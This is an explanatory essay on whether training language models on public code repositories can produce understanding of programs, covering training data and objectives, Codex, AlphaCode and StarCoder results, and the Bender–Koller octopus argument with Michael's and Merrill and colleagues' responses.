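# Can training on public code produce a system that understands programming?

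## How models learn from public code, and what "understanding" could mean

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. A code model is a language model trained wholly or largely on source code, the text programmers write to create software. Most of that code comes from public repositories, which are project folders that their owners have put online for anyone to read. OpenAI's Codex, the model behind the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, made the approach widely known, and its successors now do a good deal of ordinary programming. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that in September 2026 AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps) wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the changes people proposed on GitHub, the largest host of repositories, up from 17% in March.

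People still disagree about whether training on public code can produce a system that understands programming. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a surprising amount comes from people defining "training on public code" and "understanding" differently.

### What a public repository holds

GitHub's *Repositories documentation* defines a repository as a project's code, its files and each file's revision history. The source files contain the program and comments, which programmers write for one another and the computer ignores. Most serious projects also contain tests, small programs that run part of the project with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Each saved change, called a commit, has a short message from its author, and the commits in order make up the history. People also open issues to report bugs or ask for features, and they propose changes in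 pull requests, where reviewers comment before anyone merges the change into the project.

Software Heritage (2026), a non-profit archive of source code, holds over 27 billion unique source files from 421 million projects. Rojas reports 34.3 billion commits on GitHub in the year to September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before. If public projects follow the platform's general trend, models generate a growing share of the new code, which complicates any claim about learning from human programmers.

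A training set never contains everything in a repository. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) documented their choices in unusual detail. For source code, they took only the latest revision of each project's main branch, which left out earlier versions of the files. They collected issues and pull requests separately, removed comments by bots and replaced usernames with numbers. They also dropped pull requests that nobody had approved or merged, along with any reasons reviewers had given for rejecting them.

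More recent training recipes keep more of the structure. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) note that training sets have historically presented code as individual files. Their team at the chipmaker NVIDIA instead packed whole repositories together, placed files that depend on each other side by side, and removed projects whose files hardly refer to one another, since many public repositories are collections of exercises and snippets. They also used commit histories to build documents that give a file's first state, the real edits in order, and its final state. Finally, they collected 12.1 million pull requests, with the linked issue and the review discussion where these existed.

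Nearly all of this is static code, meaning program text with no record of what happens when it runs. Jupyter notebooks are one exception. These documents mix explanation with runnable code and often store the output of each step, and Lozhkov and colleagues kept those outputs in 4.6 million notebooks. Singhal and colleagues added logs from automatic builds and tests, which made up 1.2% of their mixture. In *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, Jain (2026) notes that the first stage of training rarely includes test outputs, crash reports, timings or records of memory use, and calls the resulting mismatch the gap between static code and runtime behavior.

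### From text to a trained model

In *How Language Models Model Programming Languages and How Programmers Model Language Models*, Guha traces how a small code model from the Qwen family processes text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an integer from a list of about 150,000. The first part of the model turns each integer into a vector of about 2,000 numbers. Thirty-six layers then refine the vectors in turn, and the last part converts the result into a probability for every token on the list. After a request for a program in the language OCaml, `let` should be more probable than `def`, because OCaml programs begin with `let` and Python functions with `def`.

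Next-token prediction trains these probabilities against real text. For a document of T tokens x₁ to x_T, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to lower

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that did come next. Take a Python file with the line `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`. When the model has read as far as the division sign, the correct continuation is `len`. A model that gave it a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it 0.9 incurs 0.11. Nothing in the formula refers to what the line does when a computer runs it. Whether a model has to learn that anyway, in order to predict well across billions of files, is one of the things people disagree about.

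Pretraining, which is next-token prediction on a very large body of text, is only the first stage of training. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the usual order for code models. Supervised fine-tuning follows pretraining and trains the model to imitate examples of good responses to instructions. Reinforcement learning on code often comes next, with the model writing programs and receiving a reward when they pass checks such as tests. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. It is still mostly next-token prediction, but on longer documents that are closer to the work the model will eventually do.

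*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the model team at the electronics company Xiaomi, describes how training was divided among stages in one recent system. The larger of its two models was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, 27 trillion of them in a text-only stage that mixed code with web pages, books and academic papers. Midtraining added repository-level code and records of agents at work. A short round of fine-tuning followed, and then reinforcement learning, which cost $2.6 million. Each reinforcement learning step drew 1,568 tasks, and the model attempted each one sixteen times. The update makes the better attempts at a task more probable and the worse ones less so. If all sixteen pass or all fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the software discards the group.

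Many of the coding tasks come from GitHub. The team takes a merged pull request, restores the project to its state before the change, and asks the model to make the change itself. Some of the project's tests must fail before the original fix and pass after it, and the team reruns them eight times to remove any with unstable results. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the model's score rose from 58.4 at the start of reinforcement learning to 72.6 at the end. The final score therefore reflects both what the model learned from text and what it learned by attempting tasks and having its work checked.

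Training stages also interact in less obvious ways. Singhal and colleagues midtrained one copy of a pretrained model on natural data, mostly from repositories. After identical fine-tuning, that copy scored 60.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, while the model without midtraining scored 59.7%. A copy whose midtraining data also included a small share of agent records scored 63.5%. The starting model had already been trained on a great deal of code, so the comparison measures the effect of adding more at that stage, not what the model first learned from code.

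### Three things to understand in one line of code

The line quoted above, `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`, is the body of a Python function, `mean(xs)`. The function adds up the numbers in a list and divides by how many there are.

The function's execution semantics are what it does when run, including its outputs, errors and changes of state for each input. For `[2, 4]`, the sum is 6 and the length is 2, so the function returns 3. For an empty list, the sum and length are both 0, so the division raises an error. For a list of words, the function crashes before it reaches the division, because `sum` starts from the number 0 and cannot add a word to it. For `[1, 2]`, it returns 1.5 in Python 3 but 1 in Python 2, which rounded down when dividing one whole number by another. The same code can therefore behave differently depending on the interpreter that runs it. Anyone can check these results by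 running the function in the right version of Python.

Whether the function should crash on an empty list depends on task intent, which is what the person who asked for the program wants it to do, including what the request leaves unsaid. Running the function cannot settle this. Suppose the request was for "a function that averages a list of numbers". A shop owner averaging the day's sales may want zero when there were none. A teacher probably would not, since a zero would look as if the whole class had failed, and might prefer a message that no marks are in yet. A programmer may want the crash, so that a mistake elsewhere is found early.

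Repositories contain traces of intent, mainly in issues and pull-request descriptions. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the raw text of both as often incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent with the merged change. When Xiaomi's team found an issue too thin to serve as a task, they had a language model write a fuller one from the accepted fix. The fix shows what the programmer did, but what the requester wanted still has to be guessed. A test that expects zero for an empty list lets a machine check that part of the intent, but somebody has to think of writing it, and *MiMo-V2.6* warns that tests may overlook required behavior or reject valid solutions.

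The same function could be part of a larger project that collects temperatures from weather stations. Every hour, another file calls `mean` on each station's readings. If a station has sent nothing, the call raises an error, which the other file catches and uses to mark the station as offline. A newcomer sees the error, takes it for a bug, and makes the function return zero for an empty list. The project then records an average of zero degrees for every offline station, which may look plausible in January.

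The newcomer lacked the design rationale, meaning why the software is built as it is and what must stay true when someone changes it. Some of this could be learned from the code, since the file that catches the error is in the same repository. But the team's reason for signaling a missing station through a crash, when an explicit check would have been easy, may be in an old commit message or review comment, or it may exist only in the memory of whoever built it.

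Someone can know a program's behavior, intent or rationale without knowing the other two. A system could predict the output of `mean` for any input and still make the newcomer's mistake, while the manager of the weather project may know exactly what the crash is for without being able to read Python. Before anyone can test a claim that a model "understands code", they need to specify which of these it understands and what standard it must meet. Philosophers may want understanding to involve more, but for most of the evidence it is enough to ask whether the model gets behavior, intent or rationale right across a wide range of cases, including unfamiliar ones.

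### The narrow question and the wide one

The narrow form of the question is whether next-token prediction on the contents of public repositories, with no other training, could yield a system that understands what programs do, what people want from them and why they are built as they are. Saved notebook outputs and build logs count as training data here because they are already stored as text in or beside the repository. Clean tests of this question are rare. Lozhkov and colleagues trained even their StarCoder2 models on Wikipedia, scientific papers and millions of questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, as well as code.

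The wide form treats a repository as something to build, run and learn from. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) applies this idea with RepoFactory, software that searched public hosting sites for Python projects with their own tests and turned them into 10,159 sealed environments. In each, an agent must rebuild an entire project from a written specification without seeing the original, and the tests score the attempt. An environment counts as valid only if the reference version of the project gets full marks and an untouched workspace gets none. The researchers had a large model attempt every environment five times, discarded the low-scoring attempts, and fine-tuned a much smaller model on the rest. The smaller model's score on NL2Repo-Bench, a benchmark that asks for whole repositories from a description, rose from 23.8 to 46.4. Some of that gain presumably comes from imitating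 a stronger model, so it does not isolate what a model learns from running code. The method also covers only part of public code, because RepoFactory skipped projects that need outside services, network access, a graphical interface or special hardware.

The two forms of the question can have different answers. A model that does well after millions of test runs may have gained little of its skill from text alone, and if training on text alone failed, the answer to the wide form could still be yes.

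Four positions recur in the debate. The first is that public code and enough computing power suffice, because a model that predicts code well enough must represent what the code does and what it is for. The second is that models cannot learn what programs do from program text, because meaning requires grounding, a link between symbols and something outside the text. The third is that repositories preserve code but lose most of the reasons for it, which stay with the people who built the software. The fourth, which Jain defends, is that models must also run code, because running it provides information about its behavior that static text cannot.

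## The case that public code and enough computing power suffice

The optimistic argument is that the next token in code often depends on what the program does or what its author wanted, so a model that represents those things should reach a lower training loss than one that does not.

### From prediction to understanding

Tests are the plainest example. Suppose a repository contains the function `mean` and, in another file, the line `assert mean([2, 4]) == 3`, a test that fails if the two sides differ. Python's grammar allows 7 after `==` just as it allows 3, so a model that has learned only what tests usually look like must spread its probability over many numbers. A model that has somehow worked out the function's result can put most of its probability on 3, and will have a lower loss on that token.

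The same is largely true elsewhere in a repository. If a program sets `count` to 0 and then adds 1 twice, a model that tracks the variable can better predict the output saved below the code in a notebook. A library function's return value limits what the next line can sensibly do with it. The comment "skip stations that sent no data" makes a check for an empty list much more likely to follow. Commit messages appear with the changes they describe, and bug reports appear with discussions of what the software should have done. A model could therefore lower its loss by representing what code does when it runs, what it is meant to do, and sometimes why it was designed that way.

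Most tokens are easier to predict than these. Indentation, closing brackets and the names of variables already in use make up much of any source file, and a model can learn to predict them without representing what the program does. But once it predicts them nearly perfectly, it can reduce its loss much further only by getting better at predicting harder tokens, such as the 3 in the test.

### The scaling hypothesis

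The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the general form of this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a text model over a hundred times larger than its predecessor. The strong version of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. Gwern contrasts this with a weaker view, attributed to DeepMind, that scale helps but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece.

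Gwern describes how a model of English improves during training, measuring its error in bits per character. Guessing at random gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is reduces that to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and each further tenth of a bit takes longer than the last. By then the remaining errors are rare and small. For example, a model that always matched "she" to "Janelle" would beat one that guessed the pronoun at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. People doing the same prediction task reach roughly 0.7 bits, and Gwern thinks the gap between a good model and a person contains most of what we call reasoning.

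A large model might instead reduce its prediction error by memorizing. Gwern answers with an example from arithmetic, in which a table of stored sums takes less room in a network than a general method for adding when there are only tens of thousands of sums. On data the size of the Internet, the table keeps growing while the method stays the same size, so the method eventually takes less room. For code, the corresponding claim is that following what `mean` does eventually takes less room than storing the answers to every test of every averaging function on GitHub.

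Some of this argument is hard to dispute. The next token does sometimes depend on a program's behavior, and a model that represents the behavior can predict that token better. The rest rests on assumptions:

- No shallower cue predicts the same tokens equally well.
- The available text contains enough of the hard cases to learn from.
- Training finds the deeper solution, when it could go on absorbing more facts and surface habits.
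- Whatever matters about a piece of software leaves some mark in its repository.

Gwern lists versions of the second and third among the reasons for doubt, along with the possibility that models would have to be impossibly large or need a different design. Gwern had found the argument logically sound but unconvincing until GPT-3 improved about as much as earlier trends had predicted. Those trends predicted only the loss, and Gwern writes "I don't know" about what a still larger model would learn.

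### Codex

Codex was the first widely noticed support for this argument from programming. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) collected 179 GB of unique Python files from 54 million public repositories and kept 159 GB after filtering. They then trained models of up to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on 100 billion tokens.

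The Codex team tested its models on HumanEval, a set of 164 small problems that it wrote by hand because GitHub already holds solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a description in words, and the model must write the rest. A program counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests, which average 7.7 per problem. The largest Codex model had a 90% chance of writing a correct function when the task was to add 1 to every number in a list, and a 17% chance when the task was to sum the odd numbers in even positions.

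| Codex parameters | Solved with 1 sample | With 10 samples | With 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

A GPT model with 12 billion parameters but no special training on code solved none of the problems with one sample. The first column of results is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with a single attempt. For k attempts, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c programs that passed, and averaged

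pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen programs are all wrong.

The increase from 28.8% to 72.3% means that Codex could often produce a correct program that was not its most likely output, but a person or a test still had to identify it. The team drew 100 programs per problem from a version of Codex further trained on correct standalone functions. Using the tests to select a program solved 77.5% of the problems, while selecting the program with the highest average probability per token solved 44.5%. Much of the benefit of drawing many samples therefore came from running them against the tests.

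Codex also began as a general text model, from the GPT-3 family. Its developers were surprised to find that this did not improve the final results and only made training converge faster. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024), however, reports that Meta's developers of Code Llama got better results for a given budget by training a text model further on code than by training the same design on code alone. The two findings are compatible if starting from a text model mainly saves training time, because faster training leads to a better score on a fixed budget.

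### AlphaCode

HumanEval's descriptions nearly spell out the program, whereas contest problems do not. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind tackled contest problems. They pretrained models of up to 41 billion parameters on 715 GB of GitHub code in twelve languages, then fine-tuned them on about 13,000 contest problems with many human solutions, each labeled right or wrong.

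For a new problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. The software ran each one on the example inputs in the problem statement and discarded those that gave wrong answers, about 99% of them. Because thousands could still remain, a second model generated more inputs, and the software grouped programs that gave the same outputs on them. It then submitted up to ten programs per problem, starting with the largest groups, on the theory that correct programs produce the same outputs while incorrect ones fail in different ways.

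In ten simulated contests on the site Codeforces, each with over 5,000 participants, AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3%. Its output also depended on the task described. For a group of selected problems, 17.1% of a smaller model's programs were correct. When the researchers reworded the descriptions to mean the opposite, only 0.1% still solved the original problems. The rate was 19.4% when they made the descriptions wordier without changing the task.

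It is less clear how much of this came from GitHub. After pretraining on GitHub alone, a model with about a billion parameters solved none of the new contest problems, even with 13,000 attempts at each. Pretraining did improve models that were then fine-tuned on contest solutions, but it achieved little without that fine-tuning. AlphaCode's successor is an even weaker test of public code alone because it drew on Google's Gemini model, as *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) notes.

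### Models trained almost wholly on repositories

In a cleaner test, reported in the appendix to the AlphaCode paper, Li, Choi and colleagues trained a series of plain next-token predictors on Python files from GitHub, with no fine-tuning, to compare their methods with Codex. The largest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, solved 17.1% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 45.3% with 100. The models mostly scored within one to three percentage points of Codex models of similar size. Text from code repositories can therefore teach a model to turn a short English description into a working function at least sometimes, presumably because the files contain so many English comments.

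These scores are somewhat inflated because the tests miss some errors. The same team checked one passing program from one of their models for each of 50 HumanEval problems and found that 30% of the programs were wrong.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022) trained PolyCoder, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, from scratch on popular GitHub projects in twelve languages. It solved 5.6% of HumanEval problems with one sample and 17.7% with 100 samples. GPT-Neo, a model of the same size trained on general text with some code, did slightly better at 6.4% and 21.4%. PolyCoder's result is weak, but it is a poor test of training on repositories alone because the training was limited. PolyCoder was trained on 2.5 billion tokens of Python, compared with the 100 billion tokens of code used for Codex, and its loss was still falling when its six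 weeks of training on a single machine ended.

StarCoderBase came much closer to the experiment the optimists would want. The open BigCode research collaboration trained this 15.5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, all from GitHub. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) report in *StarCoder* that conversations from issues and pull requests made up 7.1% of the mixture, commits 4.2% and notebooks 1.7%. The training data therefore included the pairings of code with purpose that the argument relies on. The model matched or beat code-cushman-001, from OpenAI's Codex series, and outperformed every open code model of the time that handled several languages. Training only on GitHub data could therefore produce a model as good as the early commercial assistants, though these were still far from dependable at programming.

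### What people said in 2021

*The Codex Skeptic FAQ*, a forum post from 2021, when Codex was new, lists objections from the author's programmer friends and answers them briefly. One objection is that Codex does not do the part of the job that requires hard thinking. The post replies that it speeds up writing the routine code that fills large projects. Another is that Codex makes silly mistakes, which the post says are easy to fix.

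The most important objection was that language models bring full automation of programming no closer. The author replied that Codex would make the engineers who build such models more productive, and so lead to better models. One commenter pointed out that this did not answer the objection, because better nootropics (drugs meant to sharpen thinking) might also make engineers more productive. The skeptics meant that no improved language model could ever do the whole job. The author then conceded that "nobody knows" whether scaling language models would be enough.

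Another commenter could imagine generated code being useful for prototypes, but hardly for software that people must maintain for years, at least until human-level AI arrived. As a forecast about tools, this has held up poorly, since agents now draft much of the new work on GitHub. However, those agents learned from far more than public code.

### What a low average error can hide

The reply about silly mistakes works only for mistakes that someone notices. The zero-degree readings in the weather project would be easy to miss, though easy to fix, and the loss is not much help in finding such mistakes because it is an average over tokens. Suppose one token in a million depends on how a program treats an empty list. If one model gives the right token a probability of 0.01 and a better model gives it 0.99, the better model's loss on that token is lower by about 4.6, but its average loss over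 the million tokens is lower by only about 0.0000046. A model that raised the probability of every correct token by 1%, perhaps by picking up formatting habits, would lower its average loss by about 0.01, which is roughly two thousand times as much.

Gwern claims that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction", but no real training run achieves ideal prediction. It is also an odd goal for programming, because public code contains mistakes that a perfect predictor would have to reproduce. Codex produced worse code when the code before it had bugs.

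In the early systems, loss and ability were only loosely related. Xu and colleagues compared models by perplexity, a form of the loss that can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, and concluded that on Python it tracked HumanEval scores well. One exception in their figures was CodeParrot, which trained only on Python from GitHub. It had a slightly lower perplexity on Python than GPT-Neo (2.95 against 3.00) but solved 3.6% of HumanEval, compared with GPT-Neo's 6.4%. During AlphaCode's fine-tuning, loss on unseen solutions began to rise after about 50,000 steps while the share of problems solved kept growing. Li, Choi and colleagues suspect that the model was moving probability from unusual solutions to typical ones, which raises the loss but helps when a problem needs only one correct program.

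Codex also had a weakness that one would not expect from its scores on ordinary problems. Chen and colleagues built descriptions by chaining simple operations on a piece of text, such as making it lowercase and then removing every third character. Each added operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas the researchers remark that a person who can program a chain of two operations should manage a chain of any length. Codex had evidently learned a good deal about the individual operations without learning to combine them reliably. Its successors may have needed only more scale to do so, but no one could have predicted how much from Codex's loss curve.

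The optimists' best answer is that a model need not learn rare cases one at a time. An empty list in `mean` is rare, but the rule that division by zero raises an error applies in millions of files, and a model that represents the rule predicts all of them slightly better. Gwern argues similarly that, in human decisions, general methods are useful for problems that are similar but not identical, while really rare problems may provide too few examples for people to do better than memorize the answer. The argument is therefore more persuasive for execution semantics, which all Python programs share, than for design rationale, which can be specific to one project. For example, only one project uses a crash in `mean` to mark a weather station as offline.

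## The case that program text cannot teach what programs do

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a model cannot learn even execution semantics from text alone, though this was where the optimists' case had looked strongest. In their view, the text leaves out what the model would have to learn, so larger models, cleaner data or more text would not help.

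### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as ink on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. In ordinary speech, that something is communicative intent, meaning what the speaker wants to get across. They write the relation as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

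Programming languages are a simpler case because their designers try to make them unambiguous, so the difference between what the words mean and what the speaker means matters less. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program e to be the function i that maps the program's inputs to its outputs, and the meaning of Java to be the set J of all pairs (e, i). For a Java version of `mean`, the function maps `[2, 4]` to 3 and every other list to its own result. This definition is close to what execution semantics covers, and it leaves out task intent and design rationale.

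Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is about English conversation rather than code. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, which an octopus taps. The octopus knows no English but is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander asks for comments on a homemade coconut catapult, and later for help fighting off a bear with only a couple of sticks. The octopus has never connected the words "coconut" and "stick" to anything, so it can only fall back on replies that followed similar wording in the past. Bender and Koller conclude that it would eventually give itself away. They are predicting a failure in behavior, which people can look for, whereas the philosopher John Searle, in his older Chinese Room argument, grants that a machine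 could manipulate symbols perfectly but denies that it would understand them.

### All the Java on GitHub

In their programming example, Bender and Koller imagine training any kind of language model, for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model gets only the code, with no compiler, none of the lower-level instructions a compiler produces, and no sample inputs or outputs for any program. The experimenters then give it a program and expect it to produce the correct output.

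Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and patently unfair, and say that the unfairness is their point. Anyone who has learned the semantics of a programming language knows how to execute code in it, but they argue that the text of Java programs "does not include information on how to execute them", at least for a learner that has never observed the programs' inputs and outputs.

We can reproduce the intuition by imagining a world in which Java's `+` subtracts and its `-` adds. Programmers there would write `price - tax` wherever ours write `price + tax`. A learner that read code from both worlds would find the uses of the two symbols swapped, but nothing in those uses would show which symbol adds in each world.

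Bender and Koller argue that more code of the same kind would not help, because each pair in J consists of a program and a function, and the training data supply only the programs. They also argue that a learner would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of prompt and response to produce sensible responses without learning meaning, because people constantly come up with new things to say. They allow that memorizing might still earn high scores on tests that do not require perfection.

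This answer assumes that a learner without access to meaning can only memorize. Gwern's arithmetic example suggested that a network could instead find a general method, because the method takes less space than a table of answers. The two sides therefore disagree about whether patterns in the text are enough to identify the right method. In the world with the swapped symbols, they seem not to be enough unless the text includes an assertion such as `assert 2 + 3 == 5`.

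### Unit tests

Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the Java code on GitHub contains unit tests, which record inputs together with expected outputs. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. Such a learner would have partial grounding in addition to form, so Bender and Koller do not count unit tests as evidence against their thesis.

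The concession matters a great deal for public code because real repositories contain material that pairs programs with their behavior, such as tests and, in some cases, notebooks with saved outputs. If all such material were removed, a learner would unsurprisingly be unable to recover the behavior from what was left. Whether Bender and Koller's argument applies to real repositories depends on the proviso.

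Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an essay on the debate that followed, disputes this argument. Assertions are easy to identify from their syntax, and in published code they are nearly always true. Predicting what follows `assertEquals(f(x),` therefore usually means evaluating f on x, as with the optimists' test of `mean`. The model doesn't have to be told that tests are special, because "they simply come up as a subproblem of predicting the next token". Michael grants that the learner may need some built-in tendency, perhaps to look for the few things the next token depends on. But every learning system has tendencies, and if one that general counts as grounding, then nearly every learner has some grounding.

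Michael also points to less obvious traces of behavior. Programs nearly always index arrays with whole numbers that fall within the array's length at runtime. A learner might in theory use this and other constraints to work out how arithmetic on whole numbers behaves.

A little grounding can also help a learner work out what many other words refer to. Michael imagines an octopus that knows how every color word ranks from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, but not what any of those words refer to. Once it comes ashore and is shown examples of the extremes, it can pick out lavender without ever having been shown anything lavender. In Michael's view, it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". In an online discussion of the paper, Bender accepted that a toehold plus the structure of language could in principle take a learner a long way, but did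 not say that this would amount to understanding. For programming, the question is then how much grounding the tests in public code provide.

I think Michael has the stronger argument about the proviso, because next-token prediction treats the right-hand side of an assertion the same way as any other text.

The reply does not resolve another caveat in the essay, which is that programmers choose test cases out of habit. People who test `mean` may prefer lists like `[2, 4]`, whose average is easy to check by hand. A learner that saw only such tests could not tell whether programmers preferred these lists or `mean` always returned whole numbers, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Anyone who could run the function on `[1, 2]` would find out immediately.

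### Three plus five

Bender and Koller mostly avoided saying which tasks a language model would fail, but in an appendix they named one. They gave GPT-2, OpenAI's text model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations. Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no answer. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

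The prediction failed within the year. GPT-3 was also trained only to predict text, and Michael reports that it got the arithmetic right when Gwern tried several of Bender and Koller's prompts on it. One correct small sum is weak evidence of a general method, because "three plus five equals eight" must occur often in text, but it refutes a claim that no pure language model could do the sum.

GPT-2's wrong answers were also weak evidence that it could not add. A language model continues a text plausibly, and on the web a sentence that begins "Three plus five equals" may well belong to a joke or a story. Michael argues that a model could be able to add and still produce something else, because the prompt did not make clear that the sum was wanted. A code model's mistakes may likewise not show that it lacks an ability, since its training also rewards likely text, including bugs.

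Bender and Koller did not have to give up their thesis when their arithmetic example no longer held, because the thesis is only that a system trained on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". However many tests a model passes, there could always be a more sensitive one. They also say that their thesis would seem to be contradicted if translation systems trained on unpaired texts in two languages became as accurate as systems trained on translations, but they add that one might then conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. A thesis this flexible is hard to test by experiment, which is one reason to look for a version that someone could prove.

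### What a learner could work out from assertions

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) mathematically modeled the dispute over unit tests. They asked whether a learner with unlimited computing power could work out which expressions have equal values by checking any number of assertions.

In their model, a language L is a set of strings in which expressions have values. The value of an expression e may depend on its context κ, the text to its left and right, and they write it as ⟦e | κ⟧. The learner has access to an assertion oracle, a function that compares two expressions in the same context:

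ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The oracle returns 1 exactly when `assert e == e′` would pass at that point in the program. It gives a learner far more information than a repository, which contains only the assertions that programmers happened to write. Merrill and colleagues chose it as an upper bound because any obstacle that stops a learner with the oracle should also stop one that only reads code.

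A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Simple sums meet this condition, because `2+6` is 8 wherever it appears. Python does not, because the value of `x + 6` depends on what the program has assigned to `x`.

The argument uses emulation as a stand-in for understanding. Emulation involves two procedures, μ and δ. μ turns each expression into a representation and may consult the oracle as it does so. δ takes two representations and a context, and must decide without the oracle whether the expressions have equal values in that context. A class of languages is emulatable if a single choice of μ and δ gives the right answer for every language in the class, every context and every pair of valid expressions. Roughly, μ corresponds to a trained language model, and δ to a probe, a small classifier that reads a given fact from a model's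 internal activations.

Emulation is a weaker requirement than Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, since a system can sort expressions into equal and unequal without connecting any of them to the world. The difference is smaller for programs than for physical objects such as coconuts, because a program's output is often text itself. A system that can tell that `mean([2, 4])` equals `3` has what it needs to predict that output.

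Merrill and colleagues' first theorem, that the class of strongly transparent languages is emulatable, favors the learner. To prove it, they list all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. To represent an expression, μ goes down the list, uses the oracle to check whether each string has the same value as the expression, and returns the position of the first match. The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list. In a language of sums, `2+6` and `5+3` both match `8` first and get the same number, while `2+5` matches `7` first and gets a different one. δ then only has to compare the numbers, and strong transparency guarantees that the result holds in every context.

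No practical system would learn this way, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. The theorem shows that the assertions contain enough information, but it does not show whether training could extract it.

### The hidden bound

The second theorem describes languages in which assertions are not enough. Merrill and colleagues built a family of small languages based on Python. Every program in them defines a function `leq()` that returns whether a number n is less than M, and then prints either `leq()` or `True`. The program spells out n, but the language sets M. There is one language for each whole-number value of M, such as 51 or 1,000, and one in which M is infinite, so every n is less than M.

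Suppose a learner uses the oracle to compare `leq()` with `True` for n = 3, 10 and 50, and then has to judge n = 60.

| n | Value of `leq()` if the bound is 51 | Value of `leq()` if there is no bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | True | True |
| 10 | True | True |
| 50 | True | True |
| 60 | False | True |

The three comparisons have the same results in both languages, so μ produces the same representations in both. When δ receives these representations for n = 60, it must give the same verdict in both languages. The correct verdicts differ, so δ is wrong in one of them.

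Asking more questions does not solve the problem, because any learner must stop after finitely many comparisons in the language without a bound. If the largest n it tried was 1,000, the language with a bound of 1,001 would have given it identical answers. Such a language exists for every learner, so the family is not emulatable. Merrill and colleagues liken the bound to a cryptographic key. Anyone who knows it can run every program in the language, but no finite set of assertions is guaranteed to reveal it. They conclude that assertions do not necessarily provide enough signal for a language model to emulate understanding, which they see as strengthening Bender and Koller's case.

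### How far the theorem reaches

The proof is correct, but it applies less to learning Python from GitHub than that conclusion suggests. One reason is that it counts a single wrong verdict as failure, however large n must be before one occurs. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not allow for slips, which people who understand a language make all the time, and they suggest looking for a probabilistic version.

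The proof also needs n to have no upper limit. The researchers note in a footnote that if n has a maximum, binary search finds the bound in about log n questions. With a maximum of a million, the learner first asks about the number 500,000. An answer of True means the bound is higher, and False means it is at or below 500,000. Each answer halves the remaining range, so about 20 questions are enough, or about 64 for 64-bit numbers.

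Binary search requires a learner that can choose its questions, which a model trained on repositories cannot do. If the only tests in its training data use 3, 10 and 50, it can infer only that the bound is above 50. Programmers often test values near a limit because mistakes tend to occur there, but their aim is to catch bugs, not to teach a reader the rules. Being unable to choose questions is a more realistic handicap than the one in the theorem.

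The unknown bound in the proof is part of the language. For any one fixed bound, the language is emulatable, and a model learning Python does not have to choose among infinitely many Pythons. The assertion `mean([1, 2]) == 1.5` is enough to distinguish Python 3's division from Python 2's. A limit set in a company's private configuration file is more like the hidden bound. No amount of public code would reveal that limit with certainty, and neither would a handful of tests that stay below it.

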